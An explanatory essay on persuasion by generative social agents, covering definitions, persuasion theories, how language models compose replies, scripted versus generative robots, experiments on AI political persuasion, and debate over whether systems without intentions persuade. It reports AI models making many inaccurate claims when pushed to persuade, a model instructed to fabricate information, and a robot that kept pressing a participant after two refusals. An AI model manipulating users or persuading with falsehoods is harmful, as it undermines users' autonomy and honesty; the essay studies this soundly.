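# Persuasion by generative social agents: how it works and what it means for user autonomy

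## Persuasion, persuasive technology and generative social agents

A generative social agent is a chatbot, avatar or robot that composes its own words while it talks with a person. It can try to change what the person thinks or does, using arguments that nobody prepared. In an experiment in *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT played a robot that comes to take an elderly patient to physiotherapy. The researchers wrote the fictional patient's lines beforehand but none of the agent's. The patient refused twice and then complained of a painful knee. ChatGPT answered that physiotherapy can help with knee pain, because targeted exercises strengthen the muscles around the joint and reduce inflammation. Its instructions for this dialogue listed general benefits of physiotherapy, including pain relief, but did not mention knees. The argument addressed the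 patient's objection, but it may also have been bad advice, and the researchers warn that a reply like this could harm a patient.

Some researchers call persuasion by generative social agents "agentic persuasion". Developers have built these agents for coaching, teaching, sales and care. An agent that can persuade a reluctant patient to get moving might also persuade a customer to make a bad purchase. Researchers study how agents influence users (the people who talk with them), how large the effect is, and when users remain free to make up their own minds. The answers depend partly on the operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its instructions.

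### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion is an attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour through communication that the person could in principle resist. The condition about resistance comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Eyssel and Schmiedel, 2026) instead defines persuasion by its result, as the process of creating or modifying emotions, cognitions or behaviours. By that definition, a robot that argues for ten minutes without effect has not persuaded anyone. This matches ordinary speech but is awkward for studying attempts, so it is easier to use "persuasion" for the attempt and "persuasion effectiveness" for the measured change.

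Informing aims only to leave a person knowing something, and they decide what to do with it. A robot that mentions that the session starts at ten is informing the patient. If the operator has set it up to mention the time so that the patient gets out of the chair, the same fact is part of an attempt to persuade. The choice of facts matters too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which one group of participants only turned over information cards and never talked to an AI model. The researchers had picked cards that made one option look better than the others, so even this group saw a one-sided case.

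Coercion removes a person's acceptable alternatives. If a robot could withhold lunch until the patient went to physiotherapy, its arguments would hardly matter. El-Sayed and colleagues give the threat of bodily harm as their example. In 2024 they judged that AI systems could not physically coerce people, though they expected that robotics might change this. Nudging, by contrast, changes how a choice is presented, for instance with a form on which the session is already ticked, and need not involve any argument.

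Manipulation usually means influence that misleads people or exploits their weaknesses. Its usual opposite is rational persuasion, which gives people reasons that they recognise as reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. But researchers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which appeals openly to conscious deliberation, from manipulation, which covertly undermines it. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, and note that some scholars extend the term to force and threats.

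The umbrella sense is more practical for interpreting experiments, because a researcher who sees that a user has changed their mind cannot tell from this alone whether good reasons or a trick persuaded them. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because the conversations behind it may contain both. Real conversations can also mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. Philosophers still dispute where manipulation begins, and their answers matter for the user's autonomy, the capacity to form beliefs and make choices for reasons one can examine and endorse.

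### Arguments, cues and computers as social actors

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. A person on the central route weighs the arguments, while a person on the peripheral route relies on cues such as how attractive the speaker is, how many arguments there are, or whether other people seem to agree. People tend to take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think the matter through. Attitudes formed through cues tend to be less stable than those formed by weighing arguments.

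The patient with the sore knee could take either route. One patient might consider whether stronger muscles would relieve the joint and decide that the idea is worth trying. Another might be tired, pay little attention to the reasoning and go along because the robot sounds friendly and sure of itself. Both go to physiotherapy, but the tired patient is more likely to have second thoughts later. Among later theories, the Heuristic-Systematic Model allows a person to weigh arguments and use mental shortcuts at the same time, and the Unimodel treats arguments and cues as evidence in a single process of reasoning. All of these theories describe how a receiver handles a message, and they were developed with human senders in mind.

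The psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion describe what makes people more likely to comply: reciprocity, commitment, social proof (what others do), authority, liking, scarcity and unity (a shared identity).

Persuasive technology is technology that its makers design to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion. Much of it is static, meaning that the makers fix the content in advance, as with a poster, a website or an app that sends the same reminder every evening. B. J. Fogg, who helped to found the study of persuasive technology in the late 1990s, described three roles that a computer can play for its user:

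- As a tool, it makes an action easier. An installation program that leads people through each step is an example, including steps they had not planned to take.
- As a medium, it lets people experience causes and effects, for instance in a game where players balance economic growth against carbon emissions.
- As a social actor, it uses language, plays a part such as coach or opponent, or follows social rules such as greeting and taking turns.

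One product can play several of these roles. A fitness app may count steps, simulate the user's future health and congratulate the user in the voice of a trainer. The role of social actor matters most for generative agents, since they are built around conversation.

The idea that a computer can be a social actor rests on experiments from the 1990s, in which Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers even when they agree that a computer is not a person. In a 1997 experiment, participants were more willing to do work for a computer that had earlier helped them, as if they owed it a favour. Nass and Youngme Moon attributed such responses to mindlessness, a habit of following a familiar social script without noticing that it does not fit. However, researchers who repeated early experiments about thirty years later no longer saw the effect with desktop computers.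 One possible explanation is that people have grown used to them. A robot that holds a fluent conversation gives far more social cues than a desktop computer of 1994, so the failed replications do not settle how people respond to generative agents.

### How a language model produces a reply

Most generative agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text. Given some text, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. It produces a reply to "I have a pain in my knee" in this way and does not look up a finished answer. Developers also train the model further so that its replies answer questions and follow instructions.

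The software usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, which is the main reason the same input can lead to different replies. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature *T*, a word with probability *p* is picked with a probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks them at those rates. At 0.2, the setting in the physiotherapy experiment, the exponent is 5, and the software picks the likelier word about 88% of the time and the other about 12%. Each word picked becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the next probabilities, so one different word early on can change the rest of the reply.

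Vonschallen and colleagues checked how much this matters by generating five of their physiotherapy dialogues 100 times with identical prompts. They compared the vocabulary with that of the original dialogues, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. The original model, GPT-3.5, scored between 0.64 and 0.73, against a baseline of about 0.30. Two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored between 0.56 and 0.69. The dialogues apparently had similar content in different words, but the measure compares only vocabulary. Two replies can share most of their words even if one urges the patient to come along and the other suggests staying in bed.

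An operator steers all this mainly through the system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and processes together with whatever the user says. A system prompt can give the agent a name and a personality, describe the user, supply facts or set a goal. In the physiotherapy experiment, the opening instructions gave ChatGPT the role of a robot adviser whose goal was to persuade, and in some dialogues they also described the patient as 85 years old or the adviser as assertive. The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model of Vonschallen, Eyssel and Schmiedel is a theory of how such information shapes what an agent says and how users respond.

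Instructions make some replies much more likely than others, but they do not work like the rules of a conventional program. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected the humanoid robot Pepper to a version of GPT-4 and had it advise twelve people on how to divide money, school lessons and the ingredients of a meal. The system prompt instructed the robot to argue for whichever option the participant had given the least, and not to compromise. The researchers had tested and revised this prompt several times before the study. The robot kept arguing with one participant after two clear refusals, but it gave up with two others even though they had asked for its opinion.

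### Scripted robots, hidden operators and generative agents

Until recently, nearly all experiments on persuasive robots used scripted robots, which followed persuasive lines and branching rules written before the conversation, such as "if the person says no, play line 7". Many of these experiments were also Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that appears to act by itself. A study can be both because "scripted" describes where the robot's words come from, not who controls it.

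Vonschallen and colleagues adapted their tasks for Pepper from an earlier experiment by Aimi Ghazali and colleagues, in which participants chose which of three charities should receive a one-euro donation. A robot then tried to change their choice with scripted lines while a researcher operated it remotely. Because every participant hears the same words in such an experiment, researchers can alter one feature of the robot and attribute a difference in compliance to that feature. However, the method cannot show what a machine would say on its own.

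A generative social agent uses generative AI to compose its communication during the exchange, rather than selecting from prewritten lines. Vonschallen and colleagues include chatbots, avatars, video-game characters and social robots. "Social" means that the agent takes part in a conversation, not that it has feelings. A leaflet that an operator wrote with ChatGPT falls outside the definition because its text is fixed before anyone reads it. A customer-service bot that offers a menu of stock answers is also excluded. Some agents are partly scripted. The robot Pepper's sentences were new each time, but the language model chose its gestures from a list of ready-made movements such as "bow" and "wink".

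Experimenters have had to adapt their designs. In the physiotherapy study, the researchers reversed the usual design by scripting the human's lines and letting the agent improvise, so any difference between dialogues had to come from the agent. In *Knowledge is power?*, the same group (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues) first had 51 people do a resource-allocation task with a rule-based agent that used prepared messages. For the main study, they kept the task but replaced the messages with open conversation, and 113 people held 297 conversations with generative agents.

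### The term "agentic persuasion"

In the paper that introduces the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, Vonschallen and colleagues write that researchers need to understand how "agentic persuasion" emerges from the knowledge available to an agent. They contrast this with earlier work on how people respond to prepared messages. They do not define the phrase, but a definition that fits their use is an attempt to change a person's attitudes or behaviour in which a generative social agent itself chooses the arguments, wording and timing. The word "attempt" is contentious because philosophers disagree about whether a system without intentions can attempt anything.

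Researchers use different terms for this subject. El-Sayed and colleagues write of "AI persuasion". The survey *Must Read* (2025) uses "computational persuasion", a broader term that also covers AI systems influencing other AI systems. "Agent persuasion" is the closest phrase to "persuasion by generative social agents", but also the most confusing, because *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) uses it for AI agents that change one another's answers, with no human user involved. Readers searching for work on the subject will need all of these terms and will have to check who is persuading whom in each paper.

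The term "agentic AI" can also cause confusion, because in engineering it usually means systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. IEEE's *Agentic AI*, an explainer from the engineers' professional association, describes a loop in which the model's output becomes an action that changes something outside the model, and the result comes back as new input. Such a system plans several steps, uses external tools and revises its plan. Agentic persuasion requires none of this. The physiotherapy agent produced one reply after another, with no tools and no plan that outlasted the conversation. A sales agent that looked up a customer's past purchases, wrote to the customer over several weeks and revised its offers after each answer would be agentic in both senses.

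## How a generative agent differs from a fixed message and a scripted robot

Suppose Ruth, who is 68, keeps putting off her flu vaccination. When anyone mentions it, she says last year's injection made her ill. Her clinic could try to change her mind with a poster, a reminder app, a scripted robot or a generative agent.

The designer of the waiting-room poster may have heard Ruth's complaint before and added a line explaining that the injection cannot cause flu because it contains no live virus. That answers Ruth, but it also gives the same answer to everyone else in the room, including people who never had the worry. If the designer chose a photograph of a smiling grandmother instead, Ruth has nothing to weigh against her memory of last autumn.

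The reminder app sends prewritten messages but chooses when to send them. Ruth usually opens messages at about six in the evening and ignores those that arrive in the morning, so the app moves her reminder to six. A well-timed reminder helps people who mean to go but forget. Ruth has not forgotten, and she taps "later". The app now has one more record about timing but nothing about last year's illness, because it gives her nowhere to enter a reason.

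A scripted robot in a lobby asks visitors whether they have had their vaccination. When its software detects a phrase such as "made me ill", it plays a matching line saying that a sore arm or a day of fever is common and is not flu. A nurse has checked this line, and it may be a better answer than a busy receptionist would give. One visitor, Ruth, then adds that she had a cough that began ten days after the injection and lasted until Christmas. The writers prepared no line for this, so the robot says that it understands and asks whether she would like to book an appointment.

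The generative agent is a chat window on the clinic's website. It can ask Ruth about her illness and use her answers to argue that a cough that began ten days after the vaccine probably had another cause, such as another autumn virus, because reactions usually start within a day or two. It can make this argument even if nobody at the clinic thought of it, but it can also invent a statistic. If Ruth had written that her face swelled up minutes after the injection, the agent should stop persuading her and send her to a doctor, because reassurance could do harm. The scripted robot could make the same mistake by playing its line about sore arms, but its writers could find that fault by reading the script.

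| | Poster | Reminder app | Scripted robot | Generative agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who composes the message | A designer | The app's writers | The script's writers | A language model, following the operator's instructions |
| When | Before printing | Before release; software picks the time of sending | Before the conversation | During the conversation, one reply at a time |
| What it can adapt to | Nothing about the reader | Habits, such as when the user opens messages | Replies that the writers foresaw | Whatever the user says, and any information the operator supplies |
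| Unforeseen objection | Leaves it unanswered | Sends the next reminder | Plays a stock line, or one that does not fit | Composes an answer, which may be sound, irrelevant or false |
| How predictable it is | Completely | The words completely, the timing less so | Every line is known, but not which one a given user will hear | Roughly in topic and tone, not in wording |
| Who has seen the words before the user | The designer and the clinic | The writers | The writers and anyone who checked the script | Usually nobody |

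### What experiments with scripted robots can show

Researchers have studied robots like the one in the lobby with tasks such as choosing a charity, which Vonschallen and colleagues later adapted for Pepper. In *Persuasive Robots Acceptance Model (PRAM)*, Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2020) seated 78 people one at a time in front of SociBot, a robot torso with an animated face. Each person had five one-euro coins and five coloured folders. Each folder held envelopes for several charities of one kind, such as animal charities, and the person had to put one coin into one of the envelopes. The researchers told participants that the chosen charities would receive the money. They printed only the charities' initials on the envelopes so that existing loyalties would not affect the decision.

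For each folder, the robot recommended one charity in deliberately pushy language, such as "Definitely, you need to donate". A hidden experimenter triggered the next line once the participant held the chosen envelope up to the camera. The robot complimented participants who followed its advice and gave the others a neutral acknowledgement. Average compliance was 3.12 out of 5.

That number is hard to interpret because the article defines compliance both as following the robot's advice and as switching from an earlier choice to the one the robot recommended. If the score counts how often people followed the advice, and if each folder held three charities, as Vonschallen and colleagues describe, a person choosing at random would have scored about 1.67 on average. That benchmark does not apply if the score counts switches. The study also had no group that chose without advice, so it is unclear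 how often people would have picked the recommended envelope anyway.

Another difficulty is that the charities were identified only by initials, so participants had no reason to prefer one over another and lost nothing by going along with the robot. Compliance did not predict whether people wanted to use such a robot again. Ghazali and colleagues suspect that the anonymous charities explain this, since even people with a low opinion of the robot had no reason to refuse. Ruth, however, has reasons to refuse that come from her own experience.

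Studies of scripted robots are more informative when they compare two versions of the same robot. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2018), 72 people played a game in which they mixed a drink for an alien. They made ten choices of ingredient or design, and for each they could spend an extra credit to get advice from the robot, SociBot. Some participants saw the robot with upturned eyebrows and lips, which people tend to trust in human faces, while the others saw it with both turned down. The upturned face was more persuasive, was trusted more, and provoked less reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to be limiting their freedom to choose. A robot of the opposite gender to the participant provoked more reactance but did not affect trust.

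With a generative robot, the words would not stay constant, so the same comparison would be harder to interpret. A friendlier face might lead people to talk more, and the model would respond to their longer replies with different arguments. The two groups would then have seen different faces and heard different words. For this reason, Vonschallen and colleagues describe generative agents as requiring a different kind of experiment. A researcher studying a rule-based agent changes its behaviour directly and measures how people respond, whereas a researcher studying a generative agent changes the information available to it and has to measure both its behaviour and the person's response.

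The scripted charity robot reacted only to whether participants took its advice, not to their reasons, so the experiment could not show how a machine responds to objections.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Adding branches to a script can bring a scripted robot closer to a generative agent, but the number of lines grows quickly. Suppose the robot sorts each of Ruth's replies into one of five types and has a separate line for every possible path through the conversation. To respond to six replies in a row, the writers would need 5 + 25 + 125 and so on up to 5⁶, or 19,530 lines in total. Writers avoid this by letting branches rejoin, so that the robot plays the same line whatever Ruth said two turns earlier. This keeps the script manageable, but the robot's lines no longer reflect most of what she has told it.

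Generative agents can also be partly scripted. The clinic's system prompt could tell the agent to greet Ruth, ask whether she has booked, and answer any worry about side effects with a sentence a nurse has approved. In the Pepper study, Vonschallen and colleagues used the prompt to set the order of events and the option to argue for. But the model could not reliably follow a more complicated procedure, so the researchers gave every participant the three tasks in the same order, although a conventional program could have shuffled them with a line of code.

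Some systems fall between a scripted robot and a generative agent. A clinic could use a language model only to work out what Ruth means, then have the software send the closest of 200 approved answers. This would handle unusual phrasings of a familiar objection, but not a new objection. Or the model could draft each reply and a nurse could approve it before Ruth sees it. This would be slow, but a person would again read every sentence.

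People's reactions also vary by degree. *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* cites earlier experiments in which a robot with a human-like face made people more willing to donate than a functional-looking one did, and a preliminary trial in which glowing eyes and a round head seemed to help. More social behaviour doesn't always mean more influence. Ghazali and colleagues report that, in their previous studies, a robot that only blinked was more effective than one that combined head movements, eye expressions and changes of tone. If a feature as simple as glowing eyes can increase donations, a user's social response is poor evidence that a machine has crossed some threshold.

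So most of the differences are matters of degree: how many objections a machine can handle, how much of the conversation it can use, and how strongly people react to it. Authorship is the exception, because either someone wrote or approved a particular sentence before Ruth read it, or nobody did. Adding branches to a script doesn't change this, since its makers have still seen every line. A whole system can be more or less scripted because a conversation can contain both kinds of sentence.

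This changes how an operator can check an agent. The clinic's staff can read a 200-line script in an afternoon, but they can test a generative agent only by sampling its conversations. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. If the staff hold 300 test conversations, the chance they never see the problem is 0.999³⁰⁰, about 74%. They would need roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the test conversations resemble those of real patients. In 100,000 conversations with patients, the agent would give dangerous advice about 100 times.

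Vonschallen and colleagues write that nobody can directly control a generative agent's behaviour in the way they can control a rule-based agent's. The claim is right about what the model composes but too strong about what reaches the user, because an operator can add a filter that blocks certain replies. But the filter's makers have to anticipate what the model might say, just as scriptwriters have to anticipate a patient's objections.

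### A conversation against a static message

The main direct comparison of persuasion with and without the ability to answer new objections comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom took part in three experiments, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

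Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had written, instead of having a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than reading its message. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

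A language model wrote the text in both conditions, so the gap cannot come from a difference between human and machine authors. It still has several possible causes. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven exchanges, whereas most people can read 200 words in about a minute. Participants in a conversation could object, but they also spent more time on the issue and probably met more arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that conversation, with all these differences combined, is more persuasive than a short text, but they did not test whether it is more persuasive than an article that takes nine minutes to read.

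Their other results suggest that the amount of information explains much of the advantage. They gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led models to make more checkable factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. At that rate, ten more claims would be associated with an extra shift of three points, about the size of GPT-4o's advantage over its static message. This is only a correlation across strategies, so it does not show that each extra fact moves a reader by a fixed amount. But it gives a reason to doubt that replying to objections accounts for the whole gap.

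Personalisation raised the effect by only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and political views. Models without this information could still read and answer everything the participant typed, so the result does not show that adapting to the user is worthless. For Ruth, the equivalent finding would be that an agent gains little from knowing her age and her opinion of vaccines beforehand, provided that she can tell it about the cough.

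Training a model further after it had learned from its initial text made a larger difference. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the software sent that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. Training that a developer does for its own purposes can matter as much. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Its claims were also accurate less often, by 12.5 percentage points. A script changes only when someone edits it, but a generative agent can become more persuasive and less truthful when the developer updates the model, even if the operator leaves the system prompt untouched.

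Across all the conversations, an automated fact-checker, which Hackenburg and colleagues had validated against professional human fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence made their claims less accurate. With the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. In the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a conversation shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Each conversation in that combination contained about 22 factual claims, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

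The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many facts quickly gets more of them wrong. A poster, by contrast, has room for only a few claims, and someone can check each of them before printing.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the role of quantity more directly by slowing the AI down. In one experiment, AI models competed in text chats with elite debaters who had practised against an AI. Without restrictions, the models shifted opinion 4.1 points further than the debaters did. In other conversations, the researchers limited the models to replies of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, which matched the debaters' pace,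 and the advantage disappeared. Much of a generative agent's advantage over a skilled human persuader is thus a matter of degree, based on how much it can write in the time available.

Over an average of 6.4 exchanges, the slowed-down AI wrote perhaps 330 words, not much more than the static messages of 2025. Yet it shifted opinion by nearly 10 points, compared with 7 for the static messages. This is consistent with some of the effect coming from the back-and-forth itself, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, issues and control groups.

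It is uncertain how far these findings apply to Ruth. The participants were paid, and they discussed public policy, not their own health. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will keep up long, demanding conversations with an AI outside a study. Ruth could close the chat window after one reply, while the poster would still be on the wall the next time she had to wait. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Argyle (2025) judged AI to be effective at persuasion, but not extraordinarily so.

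A change in someone's rating also doesn't show whether they will act. The clinic needs Ruth to turn up for her appointment, and the charity experiment came closer to measuring that kind of outcome because it used real coins. Later research on AI has begun to measure actions too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions and donated to charity.

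### Scripts and language models on the same robot

None of these experiments involved a robot, and none compared a generative agent with a script. To isolate the effect of generated dialogue, Pozzi, Nasato and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization and Generative Dialogue in Social Robotics for Eldercare*, ran both on the same robot, TIAGo, which has wheels, one arm and a movable head. Eighteen people under 30 and eighteen aged about 70 or more each had three five-minute conversations with it, in random order. The robot followed a script in one conversation, and GPT-3.5 composed its replies in the other two. In one of those two, GPT-3.5 also received a profile of the participant covering their education, work, interests and personality.

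The scripted robot played its next line whatever the person had said. Each line opened with an all-purpose acknowledgement, such as "I see", and ended with a question to keep the person talking. After each conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire about how enjoyable, useful, sociable and trustworthy the robot was and whether they would want to use it.

The ratings hardly differed between versions. Younger participants, but not older ones, found the scripted robot somewhat less sociable, adaptive and useful than the generative versions. No difference between any two versions was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Some participants said in interviews they had noticed a difference between the scripted and generative conversations, but their questionnaire answers did not reflect it.

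The versions may still have differed in quality, because with 36 participants and 33 comparisons in each age group, only a large difference would have passed the corrected threshold. The generative versions also took about 13 seconds to reply, against just under 10 for the script, and participants complained about the delays. The researchers ran the sessions in May 2024 with a model that was already dated, so a current one might do better.

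More importantly, Pozzi and colleagues measured acceptance, not persuasion. The robot's task was to entertain, and it had no view to argue for. In 2025, Vonschallen and colleagues reviewed other research on robots with language models. They found studies of acceptance, engagement and task performance, but none that measured whether people changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. People can enjoy talking to a robot without changing their minds, and the charity experiment suggests that they may also comply with a robot they would not want to use again.

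Small talk is also where a script is hardest to detect. If Ruth mentions her garden, "I see" followed by a question about her family is an acceptable reply. If she says that last year's injection made her ill, the same reply doesn't address her objection. A test of persuasion would therefore have to give people something to object to. Researchers could have the same robot recommend the vaccination to every visitor, using a script for half of them and generated words for the other half. They would keep the medical facts and speaking time the same, then count how many people in each group were vaccinated.

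## Whether a system without intentions can persuade

When a robot talks a reluctant patient into going to physiotherapy, most people would say that the robot persuaded her. A short argument concludes that it did not:

1. Persuasion is intentional, so nobody persuades by accident.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot persuade.

Standard definitions of persuasion require intention. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person has some freedom to refuse. A remark that changes a listener's mind by accident does not qualify. Fogg (1998) argued in *Persuasive Computers* that a rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas but does not persuade them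 to, because a storm has no purpose. If an umbrella manufacturer could make it rain, Fogg added, the rain might count as a persuasive tactic.

Fogg also assumed that machines have no intentions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a current dispute over whether this is true of language models. Some researchers hold that a model learns only patterns in the form of language and lacks the contact with meaning that an intention requires. Others think that models have the right kind of causal and historical connection to the world to have intentions towards it. Anyone who sides with the sceptics has to explain what happened to the patient and find a term other than "persuasion" for what the experiments on AI and political opinion measured.

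### Defining persuasion by its effects

One option is to define persuasion without requiring intent. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, count it as AI persuasion whenever an AI system changes what its users believe. They accept that persuasion usually requires intent, but omit it from their definition because it is hard to know whether to ascribe intent to an AI system. One of their examples is LaMDA, a language model that Google trained for conversation. In 2022, Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether the model used discriminatory language. His conversations with LaMDA convinced him that it was sentient, an effect Google had never intended, and he went public after his supervisor dismissed the idea.

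The best case for such a definition is that a changed belief has the same consequences whether or not anyone intended the change. Lemoine would have believed the same thing, and acted on it in the same way, if a colleague had secretly set LaMDA up to fool him. Researchers can also measure effects, but they have no agreed way to find a purpose inside a model.

However, the definition is too broad to distinguish persuading from informing. Suppose someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia asks a chatbot and learns that the capital is Canberra. The chatbot has altered a belief, so by this definition it has persuaded the user, and a railway app does the same whenever it announces a delay. Jones and Bergen describe a similar problem in research on deception. If every false statement counts as deception, the term no longer separates random errors from falsehoods that a system produces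 when a reward or an instruction favours them. A system that produces the second kind may be more dangerous, because a malicious operator can direct it.

Dehnert and Mongeau (2022), in *Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, have a narrower definition, in which an AI system communicates by writing, expanding or editing a message, and the message is designed to give people a new response or to strengthen or change one they already have. The system needs no intention, but the message must have a purpose, and an effect alone is not enough. The answer about Canberra therefore no longer counts as persuasion.

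The definition does not specify who the designer must be. If a marketer writes an email and an AI system polishes it, the marketer is the designer. In the physiotherapy experiment, the researchers designed an instruction to persuade, but nobody designed the argument that exercise would help the patient's knee. Either the people behind the system count as the designers, or the system can have a purpose in a sense that does not require a mind.

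### Goals without a mind

On a functional account, a system has a goal if the goal explains its behaviour, whether or not the system understands or wants anything. Jones and Bergen describe research that defines intent in this way, by a model's behaviour or training. They give three reasons why a language model might appear to be trying to persuade. Its initial training text may contain many examples of persuasion. Its developers may have rewarded persuasive replies in later training. Its current instructions may also call for persuasion, and the model has learned what kind of text follows such instructions.

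Researchers can look for these mechanisms without deciding whether the model has a mind. For instance, they could reverse the instruction and check whether the arguments change. If the physiotherapy agent were told to keep the patient in bed, and it then cited her sore knee as a reason to rest, its arguments would depend on its goal. The chatbot that names Canberra would give the same answer whatever its operator wanted the user to believe.

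Philosophers who study manipulation have developed a version of the argument that also covers systems with no instruction to influence anyone. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024), Pepp and colleagues imagine Daniel, who has been sober for three months when he sees someone who looks like his former drinking partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The sight of the stranger has changed his desires without engaging his reason, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

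They compare this with an imaginary Instagram algorithm. An engineer trains it to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, but it unexpectedly ends up showing them extremist propaganda and gun advertisements because these hold their attention. The propaganda appears partly because it keeps people watching, whereas the stranger's face looks the way it does for reasons unrelated to its effect on Daniel. For Pepp and colleagues, this difference makes the algorithm manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, likewise argues that an influence can be non-accidental because of its function, even if no one intended it.

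By the same test, an agent persuades in this functional sense if it produces a message because such messages tend to influence people in a certain direction. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most persuasive reply, participants received that reply because of its predicted effect. No person chose it, and this explanation doesn't require the model to want the participant to agree.

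Many things have functions, though. A flower has its colour partly because the colour attracts bees, but nobody would say that it persuades them. Defenders can answer that persuasion also needs communication with someone who could weigh the message and reject it. The test is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on facts about training that outsiders rarely have. A user who receives a warm, encouraging reply cannot tell whether training favoured warmth for its effect on people or the model picked up the tone from friendly web forums. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that even researchers cannot always identify the mechanism behind apparently deceptive behaviour.

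### Persuading with a machine

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, takes up an idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and treats AI as a technology of persuasion. On this view, people persuade one another through AI, as they have long done through radio and television. The intention belongs to the purveyors, the people or companies that provide the technology and put it to use. McKenna does not find it promising to loosen the definition of persuasion or to argue that AI systems have mental states.

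On this reply, the argument is sound and AI systems cannot persuade, but they do not need to, because someone else is doing the persuading. The reply requires no theory of machine minds, and it fits the way people talk about older media. People accept that a party can persuade voters with a campaign poster, though nobody thinks the poster has intentions.

But a party has read its own poster, whereas the purveyor of a generative agent may never see the arguments that the agent makes. It is therefore important how much of an argument a persuader must have in mind. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, give four conditions for rational persuasion. A person A rationally persuades a person B to adopt an attitude, such as a belief, if:

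- A brings it about that B adopts the attitude;
- A does so only by giving B reasons for adopting it;
- B adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons; and
- A intends all of the above.

Mitchell and Douglas present these conditions as jointly sufficient, so other kinds of rational persuasion may exist. The word "only" excludes hypnosis and threats. The condition about recognising reasons excludes a patient who listens to the robot's argument about stronger muscles but goes to physiotherapy to get away from its voice. They also count only facts as reasons, so an agent that convinces someone with a statistic it made up has not given that person a reason, even if the purveyor's aims were honest.

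McKenna puts the purveyor in the place of A. The purveyor uses the technology to provide reasons, the user changes an attitude because of them, and the purveyor intends this to happen. Some purveyors will not know which reasons the agent gives, or even which attitude it argues for. For these cases, McKenna suggests a more general intention, that the user adopt an attitude based on some reasons the technology provides. A clinic could then rationally persuade Ruth, the patient who blamed her flu vaccination for a long cough, with an argument about the timing of side effects, even if nobody at the clinic had thought of that argument.

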